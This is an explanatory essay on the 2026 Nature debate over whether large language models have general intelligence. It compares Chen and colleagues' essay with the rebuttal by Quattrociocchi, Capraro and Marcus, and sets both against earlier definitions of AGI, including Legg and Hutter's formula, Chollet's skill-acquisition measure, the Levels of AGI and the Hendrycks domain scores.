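# Do benchmark scores show general intelligence? The February 2026 rebuttal in Nature by Marcus and colleagues

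## The essay, the rebuttal and the criteria each side used

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with broad, human-like ability across many kinds of task, unlike a narrow system such as a chess program, which can beat almost anyone at chess but do nothing else. There is no agreed definition more precise than this. The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, found in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that the field has no generally accepted test for it. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026), George Musser reports that machines reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions, but still lack essential faculties by others.

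The dispute is about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM learns to predict the next word of a text by training on an enormous amount of writing. Its developers then usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, points out that predicting words takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few thousand exam questions with known answers or a batch of programming jobs that a computer can check.

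In February 2026, Nature published an essay in which four researchers argue that current LLMs already have general intelligence, and a rebuttal by three others. The three reply that people who make such claims mistake high scores, often on tests that developers can game, for the real-world flexibility that the term AGI used to mean.

### The two texts

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) is an invited Comment, Nature's format for argued opinion, and appears in volume 650, pages 36 to 40. Eddy Keming Chen, the lead author, is a philosopher of science. Mikhail Belkin works on the theory of machine learning, Leon Bergen is a linguist and computer scientist, and David Danks studies the ethics and policy of AI. Erika Johnson, who described the essay for the University of California, places all four at the San Diego campus and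 reports that the essay came out of a year of discussion among them. (*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, has Danks at the University of Virginia.) The essay was online by 3 February, the date of the Leiter Reports blog post *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), which drew 51 responses, many from philosophers and many hostile.

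The rebuttal, "Statistical approximation is not general intelligence", is by Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus, listed in that order in the references of *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026). Quattrociocchi is a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome who studies how AI and online systems affect what people know. Capraro studies human behaviour at the University of Milan-Bicocca. Marcus is an emeritus professor at New York University who has written six books on AI and cognitive science and founded an AI company that Uber later bought. Many readers met the argument through Marcus's newsletter, where the three published a longer version with references, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. A New Savanna blog post, *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), quoted that version at length on 18 February.

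Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had already announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived, and such announcements continued after Chen and colleagues published their essay. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society remarked that he gave no definition, test or threshold. Because Chen and colleagues gave criteria, their essay is easier to criticise than Huang's announcement and much more useful.

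### Breadth, depth and paradigm cases

Chen and colleagues begin with what they describe as a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They then refine this to sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability, "with 'sufficient' anchored by paradigm cases", as quoted by the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. Breadth means ability in several domains, and they list mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means doing well within those domains.

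A paradigm case is an example so clear that any account of the concept must classify it correctly. Human beings are the paradigm case of general intelligence, and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, however fast it calculates. Chen and colleagues hold that no sharp line separates the two and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. They decline to stipulate a definition and work from real and imagined cases, "from Einstein to aliens to oracles", as a respondent on Leiter Reports quotes them. Their method is to start with the clear cases, look for what distinguishes them, and ask which side a new case falls on.

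A calculator has depth without breadth. Agüera y Arcas thinks the earliest LLMs had the reverse, being general but barely articulate, and he dates the start of AGI to them. Chen and colleagues require more than he does, and would not count a system that could chat about everything but do nothing well.

People and calculators are paradigm cases, but they differ in many ways at once, so comparing them does not show which differences matter. People work across many subjects and do well in several, learn on the job, set their own goals, catch some of their own mistakes and carry on when a task changes halfway through. Chen and colleagues choose breadth and depth as their criteria, while Quattrociocchi and colleagues choose robustness, adaptation to the unfamiliar and self-direction. Both choices fit the human and the calculator equally well. A good part of the disagreement therefore arises before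 anyone looks at test results.

Feser objects to the definition on other grounds. He finds it circular, because "cognitive" tasks are ordinarily the ones that take intelligence, and too broad, because a good enough imitation of intelligence would satisfy it. He also thinks it lists things that follow from intelligence, such as mathematics and science, but omits what intelligence is, which for him is the power to form abstract concepts, join them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. The charge of circularity seems the weakest, since the list of domains gives the definition some content of its own. The complaint about imitation is more serious. But Feser regards it as a conceptual truth that computers can only simulate intelligence, whatever they do, and compares them to stage magicians, whose methods could never produce real magic. No finding about LLMs could count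 for or against that position. Findings could count against the rebuttal, which makes it more interesting, because Quattrociocchi and colleagues appeal to evidence about how the systems behave.

A smaller difficulty is that Chen and colleagues slide from "general intelligence" to "AGI". *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the essay, points this out and adds that AGI, unlike general intelligence, is associated with science-fiction robots and superhuman machines. The post also treats human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the essay's title question is yes in one sense and no in another. The change of term matters for the rebuttal because concluding that LLMs constitute AGI makes the history of that technical term relevant. The history would matter little if the claim were only that LLMs have general intelligence, in a sense drawn from how we judge people.

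### What the essay does not require

Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues reject four requirements for general intelligence. They don't require perfection, because few people have perfect knowledge even of their own specialism. They don't require universality either, because no individual can do every cognitive task, and no human can control eight arms independently as an octopus does. A machine need not resemble a human, because the human brain is only one possible design for a thinking system. Nor does it have to exceed human mental capacity, which would make it a superintelligence. Chen told Johnson that people often confuse general intelligence with superintelligence.

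In answering objections, the authors name more things that general intelligence does not require. They argue that it does not require a body, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Speed, efficiency and profitability may result from general intelligence but do not define it. Learning from few examples is not required either, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays no worse than one who took a single year. They also say autonomy is unnecessary, comparing LLMs to an oracle that answers only when asked.

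Each exclusion has some justification, but together they remove much of what a sceptic would want to test. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, pointed out that the essay's starting definition measures a system against what humans can do, yet its authors call it an anthropocentric bias to count the tasks that humans do with their bodies. They could answer that moving one's limbs is not a cognitive task, but they would then have to explain which tasks are cognitive, so Feser's complaint about the word has some force after all.

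Ruling out perfection as a requirement also does not fully answer Quattrociocchi and colleagues. They ask for reliability, which is a matter of degree, and a system can be reliable while falling well short of perfection. On "hallucinations", the confident false statements that LLMs sometimes produce, Chen and colleagues reply that people have false memories and cognitive biases but are still intelligent. A reader on Daily Nous answered that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge ends, and that her errors would probably cluster there, whereas an LLM's errors are unpredictable. Whether that is true of current models is an empirical question, but the objection is about the pattern of errors, so pointing out that humans also err does not answer it.

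### Three tiers of evidence and the inference from behaviour

Chen and colleagues do not rest their case on one decisive test. They arrange the evidence in three tiers, each more demanding than the one before, and Johnson summarises what each contains:

- The Turing-test tier takes its name from Alan Turing's proposal of 1950 to ask whether a machine could pass for a human in written conversation. It covers basic literacy and adequate conversation.
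- The expert tier covers gold-medal performance at international olympiads, problems at doctoral level in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier covers revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

According to the essay, the best current models meet the Turing-test and expert tiers. (In one Turing test, also at San Diego, judges took a 2025 model for human more often than they did the actual humans.) The superhuman tier is included for completeness, but it can't be a requirement for general intelligence because nearly all humans would fail it. Chen and colleagues go further and say that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than LLMs have already provided.

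That remark depends on a rule about how to judge minds. The authors write that we do not look inside other people's heads to assess their intelligence. We "infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", and they want the same rule for machines. They add: "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates." They argue that we credit a stranger with general intelligence because of what the stranger says and does, and that LLMs now supply evidence of that kind over a wider range than any one stranger could. They conclude that anyone who credits the stranger but not the LLM must give a reason, which cannot simply be that the LLM is a machine.

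Tim Maudlin, a philosopher who posted the same reply on both blogs, thinks there is such a reason. He argues that we start from our own case and credit others with intelligence when we have grounds to think they are doing something relevantly similar to what we do. Those grounds include the speaker having an ordinary human brain and not cheating with a phone. Similarly, he says, a quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple in a shop grew on a tree, but not once you learn that many people have been working hard on convincing fakes. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, makes a similar point about design. He says engineers build LLMs to produce language that passes for human, so treating that success as proof of intelligence means building and grading the system by the same test.

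This is a good objection to treating humans and machines exactly alike. It is much stronger against evidence from conversation, where a judge relies mostly on whether answers sound right, than against evidence from hard mathematical problems, where a proof that only looks valid fails. Salvaggio himself accepts that code either runs or does not, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can. The objection therefore weakens the essay's Turing-test tier more than its expert tier.

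Maudlin also makes a stronger claim, that behaviour alone could never be enough to show intelligence. In principle, a gigantic look-up table with a stored answer for every possible input could give all the right replies, and no one would think it intelligent. This refutes anyone who defines intelligence by its outputs, but Chen and colleagues don't need that definition. As Feser reports it, they rely on inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for what one observes. The table would be larger than the visible universe, so it can't explain what a real computer does. A critic has to name a lesser process that could fit inside an actual LLM and produce the same output. One candidate is what the rebuttal calls "statistical approximation", which means producing human-like output from learned regularities, without the abilities that produce such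 output in people.

### Both sides claim flexibility

Both sides take intelligence to involve adaptability, so their dispute is not just over the meaning of the word. Chen told Johnson that what matters is whether LLMs show the "flexible, general competence" characteristic of human thought, and he concludes that they do, insofar as individual people do. The essay also responds to the objection that LLMs are "stochastic parrots", systems that recombine patterns from their training data and must therefore fail on truly new problems. It would not need to answer that objection if success on familiar problems were enough to show intelligence.

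The two sides' standards overlap more than the titles of their papers suggest, since both require competence that reaches beyond what a system has rehearsed. They disagree about a few points of definition, especially autonomy, and about what counts as evidence. Chen and colleagues think that strong results across many domains are themselves a sign of flexibility if they don't come from a single hand-built ability. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think that a system could achieve such results without being flexible, and that one has to look at what happens when conditions change.

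### The rebuttal as five premises

Quattrociocchi and colleagues write in continuous prose and do not number their claims. Their longer version contains five that the argument needs.

1. AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments and tasks, unfamiliar ones included. Those who now equate it with broad success on tests have changed its meaning.
2. The evidence that current systems have AGI, the essay's evidence included, consists mostly of performance on tests.
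3. Developers can raise a test score without raising the ability it is meant to measure, and even an honest score may not carry over to conditions unlike the test.
4. Equal outputs can come from unequal processes, so answers like a human's do not establish the abilities that produce such answers in humans.
5. Outside tests, current systems fall short of what AGI originally meant.

These claims are of different kinds. The first is a historical claim about what the word meant, combined with a recommendation to keep that meaning. Someone could accept the history and reject the recommendation. The claim that the evidence is mostly test performance is about what Chen and colleagues wrote, so a reader can check it against the essay. The claims about gaming and unequal processes are general warnings about inference, and they could be sound even if every current model had general intelligence.

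Only the claim that systems fall short outside tests is directly about what AI can and cannot do. The longer version lists several failings to support this claim. Today's models lack persistent goals, struggle with reasoning over long tasks, and depend on people to set their tasks, judge the results and correct them. They are also brittle, sensitive to how a user words a request, and inconsistent outside prepared tests. The authors cite studies from 2023 to 2025 on medical AI, workplace automation and companies' returns from AI as real-world evidence.

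Only some of these failings count against the essay by its own criteria. A lack of persistent goals is irrelevant, because Chen and colleagues say explicitly that intelligence does not require autonomy. But their definition does require depth, and if a model solves a problem and then fails when someone rewords it, its performance in that domain looks superficial. The same is true if it loses track of a long piece of practical reasoning. So if the rebuttal is right that current models are brittle and lose track in this way, it damages the essay's argument even if the two sides disagree about what AGI meant twenty years ago.

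The warning about unequal processes is in some tension with the claim about shortcomings. The warning is against inferring too much from what a system does, but the shortcomings are themselves things that systems do or fail to do. The authors can partly defend treating failures differently from successes, because a shortcut may produce a right answer, while a system with a robust ability should not fail repeatedly at tasks that call on it. Still, failures need as much interpretation as successes, because people with robust abilities also fail when they are tired, rushed or badly briefed, and we do not conclude that they lack the ability.

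### Not shown and not achieved

Marcus and colleagues conclude both that nobody has shown that AGI exists and that it does not exist, and they do not always distinguish the two claims. For the first, they write that success on tasks, even when impressive, "is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence". For the second, they write near the end that current systems "do not exhibit the flexible, self-directed competence" that the original concept was meant to capture. Between these passages, they write that they see no evidence that systems have met the original standards, which could be read as either claim.

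If gaming explains the benchmark scores, then the scores are not evidence for or against general intelligence. Similarly, a broken thermometer that reads 20 degrees gives no reason to believe that the room is or isn't at 20 degrees. Concluding that general intelligence has not been achieved requires evidence of actual shortcomings and a standard that makes them disqualifying.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues grant that a system with general intelligence would presumably do well on benchmarks. Suppose it nearly always would, and let *q* be the chance that a system without general intelligence scores equally well. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, a high score multiplies the odds that a system has general intelligence by about 1/*q*. If *q* is one half, the odds double. Gaming the benchmarks pushes *q* towards 1, where a high score carries no information.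 But *q* cannot exceed 1, so a high score cannot be evidence against general intelligence.

The same calculation helps explain the disagreement about whether evidence accumulates. Take five tests, each with a *q* of one half, so that a high score on any one doubles the odds. If the tests' flaws are independent, five high scores multiply the odds by 32. If a single flaw inflates all five scores, together they count for hardly more than one. Chen and colleagues rely on independence when they say that evidence accumulates. Quattrociocchi and colleagues rely on something close to a shared flaw when they write that benchmark performance, "even across many tasks", is insufficient. Developers who train on material resembling one popular benchmark probably do so for others too, so the flaws are unlikely to be wholly independent. But a single flaw is just as unlikely to account for success in conversation,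 olympiad mathematics and programming. The combined multiplier therefore probably lies between 2 and 32, and narrowing that range requires evidence about particular tests.

In their shorter statements, Marcus and colleagues mostly claim the weaker conclusion. In the abstract of the preprint *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, they argue that task performance is insufficient, that approximation is being confused with intelligence, and that AGI is being redefined. They do not separately claim there that current systems fail. Capraro's social media summary, reproduced by New Savanna, argues that claims of AGI shift the definition, confuse benchmark performance with handling novelty, and ignore that the same output can come from different processes. None of these points shows that AGI is absent. New Savanna nevertheless put them under the heading "AGI has NOT been achieved",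 a natural slip because readers care more about the machines than about the state of an argument.

The two conclusions could also become outdated for different reasons. "Not achieved" describes the models of early 2026, based on studies of even older ones, so better models could make it false even if the original reasoning was sound. "Not shown" depends on the evidence offered so far, and would no longer hold if someone offered evidence that gaming could not explain.

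### Is "benchmark" a fair word for the essay's evidence?

The longer version states that "much of the argument" for AGI having arrived rests on benchmark performance, and it cites the essay as its example. How fair this is depends on what counts as a benchmark. In the strict sense, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which describes the doctoral-level problems in the essay's expert tier. The olympiads fit less well. They have fixed tasks and strict marking, but the problems are new each year, so a model taking the current paper cannot have seen it in training. A Turing test has no fixed questions. The judges ask what they like, and the score is the share of them who take the machine for a person. It is still a test, and people have gamed it, but not by the methods that work on an exam.

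There is no agreed way to score competent creative and practical reasoning, which the essay also places in the expert tier. Chen and colleagues also count as evidence the help that LLMs give researchers and the public's everyday use of them, neither of which is a test. When a researcher brings a model a problem from current work, there is no answer key that could leak and no leaderboard on which to compete. *Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (2026), Mindplex's magazine account of the essay, says that Chen and colleagues treat AGI as already built into the world's infrastructure.

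The phrase "much of the argument" is therefore defensible, but saying outright that the essay equates intelligence with benchmark scores would not be. The longer version sometimes comes close to saying this. It says that AGI has lately become a synonym for strong performance on standardised benchmarks, which is not how Chen and colleagues define it. It also describes a recurring tendency to treat behaviour as "decisive evidence" of intelligence. Chen and colleagues do infer intelligence from behaviour, but they deny that any single test is decisive, and they put the Turing test on the lowest tier.

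Evidence from real use has its own weaknesses. Benchmarks record failures as well as successes, but reports of helpful models come mostly from the people the models helped, and nobody counts the attempts they abandoned. Use also mixes the model's contribution with the user's. A mathematician who gets a good idea from an LLM has chosen the problem, phrased the request, thrown away the bad answers and recognised the good one, so judging the model's success requires knowing how much of the work the person did. Marcus and colleagues' point about human scaffolding, the help and software around a model that set its task and check its work, applies to these cases, but their point about gaming does not.

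## What general intelligence meant before the dispute

Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence, and that researchers understood it roughly this way for many years. They accuse Chen and colleagues of making AGI look achieved by redefining it. That charge can be checked against the early definitions.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the term in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on how new technology might change warfare. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. They could be modelled on the brain but did not have to be. This earliest known definition was largely practical, since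 much of it concerns whether a machine can do a person's work.

Gubrud's usage did not catch on. The term spread through a book that two AI researchers, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, were editing around 2002. As Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, they feared that their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel wanted to avoid "strong AI", partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an insulting name for machines like IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. He liked that the new term echoed the *g* factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure, but he had doubts about "general" because any real system will be better at some problems than at others.

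In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), Goertzel and Pennachin describe AGI as AI with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control. They say it can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was built. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, a chapter for the same book, Voss (2002) equates general intelligence with "the ability to learn anything" and says the learning should be self-directed.

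The editors, Pennachin and Goertzel, took learning seriously. Their own chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, discusses the General Problem Solver, an early program that solved puzzles by breaking them into smaller ones. Despite the program's name, they refuse to treat its puzzles as general problems because it learned nothing from them. Wang and Goertzel, introducing a later volume, describe general intelligence as a capability that can extend to fundamentally new areas. The history supports the rebuttal well here, because the people who popularised the term would not have called a machine an AGI if it could do many things but could not learn new ones.

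The claim that the meaning stayed stable is weaker. Goertzel and Pennachin concede that general intelligence "is not a fully well-defined term", and Wang and Goertzel treat its exact definition as one of the questions the field exists to answer. Rohrer admits in *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark* that AGI researchers don't yet know how they will tell whether they have succeeded. He wanted a benchmark to help settle the matter, and listed breadth and low cost among the qualities it should have. These researchers agreed more on how general intelligence differed from "narrow" AI, such as chess programs, than on a standard that a machine could pass or fail.

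When earlier AGI researchers named a standard, it was sometimes one that the rebuttal now rejects. Pennachin and Goertzel call the Turing test "a sufficient but not necessary criterion" for AGI. In his 2014 survey, *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel writes that it may be fairly straightforward to test for human-level AGI, for example with the Turing test or by seeing whether a robot can graduate from school or university. He expects partial progress to be harder to measure. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite this survey as evidence that AGI researchers valued open-ended learning over predefined tasks, but they use the Turing test as their example of a test that machines can pass by superficial tricks.

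The sceptics may well be right about the test, which even Chen and colleagues put on their lowest tier. But they too have revised the standard, in their case upwards, after machines began to meet it. That can be reasonable, because researchers who had never seen a fluent machine had little way of knowing how much fluency would prove.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter later collected informal definitions of human intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) and condensed them into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula for scoring any agent, including people, animals and programs. Marcus and colleagues rely on this mathematical definition as a statement of the original standard for general intelligence.

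The agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins money for a correct guess. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, guessing none or two may be better, and an intelligent player will notice this after some rounds and switch. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, problem or test fits this pattern. An agent's score is

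Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

with one term in the sum for every environment μ in the set E. The symbols mean the following:

- π (pi) is the agent. Formally it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is a single environment, including whatever rewards it hands out.
- E is the set of all computable environments, those whose behaviour a computer program could in principle reproduce, provided that the total reward on offer is never more than 1.
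- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment receives. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's "universal intelligence", its rewards added up with these weights.

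The weights are needed because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter choose them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, an intelligent person continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated rule fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that bets on simple patterns should do well on average, and the weights raise its score accordingly. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

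Suppose the formula covers only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A specialist that gets the full reward of 1 in the simplest environment and nothing in the others scores 0.5. A generalist that gets 0.6 in each scores 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.075 = 0.525, which is higher even though the specialist does much better in the simplest environment.

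The margin is narrow because this specialist excels in the environment with the greatest weight. If it excelled only in the third environment, it would score 0.125. Legg and Hutter place Deep Blue in that position, since chess takes many bits to describe and the machine can do nothing else. They conclude that a crude program that only tallies which actions have brought rewards would be more intelligent by their measure. But a generalist that earned 0.55 everywhere would score 0.481 and lose to the original specialist, so the formula rewards breadth without strictly requiring it.

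### A definition that ignores how the agent works

The measure supports the rebuttal on flexibility. Legg and Hutter call flexibility "a defining characteristic" of intelligence, and point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Because E contains every computable variation on every task, an agent gains very little from handling only the familiar version of a task.

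Performance on long tasks also counts towards this measure. In another of their examples, an agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. It gets a small reward at once for resting, or a larger one for climbing up and sliding down. The climb itself earns nothing, so an agent that looks only one step ahead will rest for ever. If current LLMs do lose track of long tasks, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues maintain, that would lower their score on this measure.

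But the measure does not depend on how the agent works. A third agent in the toy case could earn 0.6 in every environment by consulting a giant look-up table like the one in Maudlin's objection, and it would also score 0.525. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence and call their approach "unabashedly functional". They say they do not care whether a machine uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, so long as it can solve a huge range of problems. They respond in the same way to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a system gives good answers in Chinese without understanding any of them. They hold that understanding matters only as far as it affects performance.

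This is awkward for Marcus and colleagues, who cite the formula as a statement of what AGI originally meant and then argue that similar behaviour gives "no insight" into whether the underlying processes support general intelligence. These positions are compatible if an agent's inner process is merely a clue to how it would behave in untried situations. A system that answers by shallow association may well fail when conditions change, and that failure would lower its score under the formula. But Legg and Hutter's measure does not support the view that an agent with the right behaviour across all those environments could still lack intelligence because it used the wrong process.

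The measure also does not require an agent to choose its own goals, because the reward comes from outside. An LLM that waits for questions fits the framework, with the question as the observation and the answer as the action. The longer version includes autonomous, goal-directed behaviour among the original standards. Goertzel and Pennachin ask for autonomy, as does Voss, but the formula does not imply it.

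Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning the measure into a practical test is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter propose running the agent in a large sample of simulated environments and weighting the results by complexity. That would be an unusually varied benchmark, so their definition is hard to use as an argument against benchmarks in general.

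Legg and Hutter offer a good argument against *defining* intelligence by a benchmark. They compare it to defining randomness by a fixed list of tests. If mathematicians did that, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed every test. Legg and Hutter argue for keeping the strong definition and accepting that every test of it is imperfect. The rebuttal makes much the same distinction between scoring well and being intelligent.

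The formula also sets no threshold for AGI. Its scale runs from an agent that acts at random up to a theoretical ideal that no computer could run. Legg and Hutter are not sure that people would score well, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that they see no evidence that systems have met "the original standards", but this formula doesn't specify what level of performance would have met them.

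### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, an AI researcher, offers a definition that suits the rebuttal better. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. This definition takes into account the system's priors (the knowledge it started with), its experience (such as practice or training data) and how far the tasks differ from anything it has met before. He calls skill "merely the output" of intelligence. With unlimited data or enough built-in knowledge, developers can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks even if it can hardly generalise.

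If two people play a card game equally well, but one needed ten games to learn it and the other ten thousand, a test of skill cannot tell them apart. On Chollet's definition, the first is much more intelligent, assuming they started with the same knowledge. Chen and colleagues take the opposite view, citing a chess master who took ten years to reach that level. Such a player is no worse for having taken so long, and nobody would deny that the slower learner has general intelligence, so efficiency looks more like a measure of how much intelligence someone has than a minimum requirement for having it. But this defence works only for tasks that allow ten years of practice, and a sufficiently slow learner will fail at an unfamiliar task that must be done within a week.

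Chollet gives a reason why an excellent score might reflect little intelligence, which is that the same score indicates less intelligence the more preparation the machine has had. This reason depends on the machine's history, not on what goes on inside it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues do not cite Chollet, although they cannot get such a reason from Legg and Hutter.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, warns that definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems easily meet them. Tests based on Chollet's definition risk being too narrow, because they use one class of abstract puzzle and may measure a talent for those puzzles rather than general intelligence.

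### Levels of AGI and economic value

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises the principles they drew from nine earlier definitions and case studies. Under these principles, AGI depends on what a system can do, and requires neither a particular process nor consciousness. The tasks should have real-world value, but the system need not be deployed, since legal or safety concerns might prevent that. Morris and colleagues also expect a general system to manage "metacognitive" tasks such as learning new skills.

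Morris and colleagues grade systems on performance and generality. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes performance as depth of ability compared with people, and generality as breadth of tasks. According to *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), performance has six levels, from no AI at level 0 to level 5, where a system outperforms every human. A level 4 system must match at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Deep Blue reaches that level as a narrow system, but no general system had done so. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel later objected to the simple division into narrow and general, and proposed five degrees of generality instead.

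Chen and colleagues' "breadth and depth" therefore had a published precedent more than two years before their essay. Legg, who had suggested the term AGI and co-written the formula on which the rebuttal relies, also co-wrote the Levels paper. The Levels were therefore hardly an outsider's misunderstanding of the concept, though Quattrociocchi and colleagues may still regard them as weakening it. The Levels paper also leaves room for the rebuttal's interest in mechanisms. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) notes that Morris and colleagues would consider definitions based on processes if research into models' inner workings ever made such processes measurable. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google researchers have since added a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

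Marcus and colleagues also complain that some people have redefined AGI in economic terms. The best-known example is OpenAI's charter of April 2018, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, trace an earlier version of this idea to Nils Nilsson, who suggested in 2005 that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs that people get paid for. Gubrud's 1997 definition already included a similar practical test.

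OpenAI's wording does not obviously weaken the term either. No individual person outperforms other people at most kinds of paid work, so by this standard nobody has general intelligence. It also requires autonomy, which Chen and colleagues do not. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had used a much weaker definition, AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They reject it because a narrow technology like the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues also reject profitability as a requirement, so the complaint about economic redefinition applies to companies and not to their essay.

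### Ten domains and a score out of a hundred

For Hendrycks and colleagues, an AGI is an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Marcus is one of the authors. To make the definition measurable they turn to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built up from a century of statistical work on test results. They take ten broad abilities from it, give each a weight of 10%, and divide each into narrower tasks. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

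| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Novel problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
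| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (%)** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's score of 57% was more than double GPT-4's, but the authors still saw a wide gap and thought a score of 100% unlikely within a year. Later systems have overtaken that 2025 model, but researchers still use the table. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) takes its machine scores from it.

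Chen and colleagues could reasonably dispute some of the domains. They say that general intelligence does not require speed, and an adult who is blind and deaf would lose most of the 20 points for vision and hearing, yet no one would doubt that person's intelligence. General intelligence therefore cannot require a full score. But even without the speed, vision and hearing domains, GPT-5 would score only 44 out of 70, or 63%, and long-term memory would account for 16 of the 26 missing points.

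That pattern complicates the rebuttal. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe the paper as reaffirming robustness, dependable generalisation beyond benchmarks and resistance to systematic failure as "essential criteria" for AGI. None of these is among the ten domains. The closest domain is on-the-spot reasoning, which tests problems that a system cannot solve from learned habits alone. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 on it, losing two of the four points for induction (working out a hidden rule from examples) and the single point for adapting to a rule that only feedback reveals. Its worst result was zero for storing new information. That is a serious fault by the standards of Voss and of Goertzel and Pennachin, who wanted machines that keep learning, but it is more specific than general inflexibility.

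The paper supports the rebuttal better when it describes "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another. A model that cannot store memories can reread a very long transcript instead, which works until a task runs for days or weeks. A model that recalls facts unreliably can look them up with a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality. They also warn against relying on their own total score, because a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia if it scored nothing for memory storage. They therefore recommend reporting the whole profile of scores, and they concede that other weights would be reasonable.

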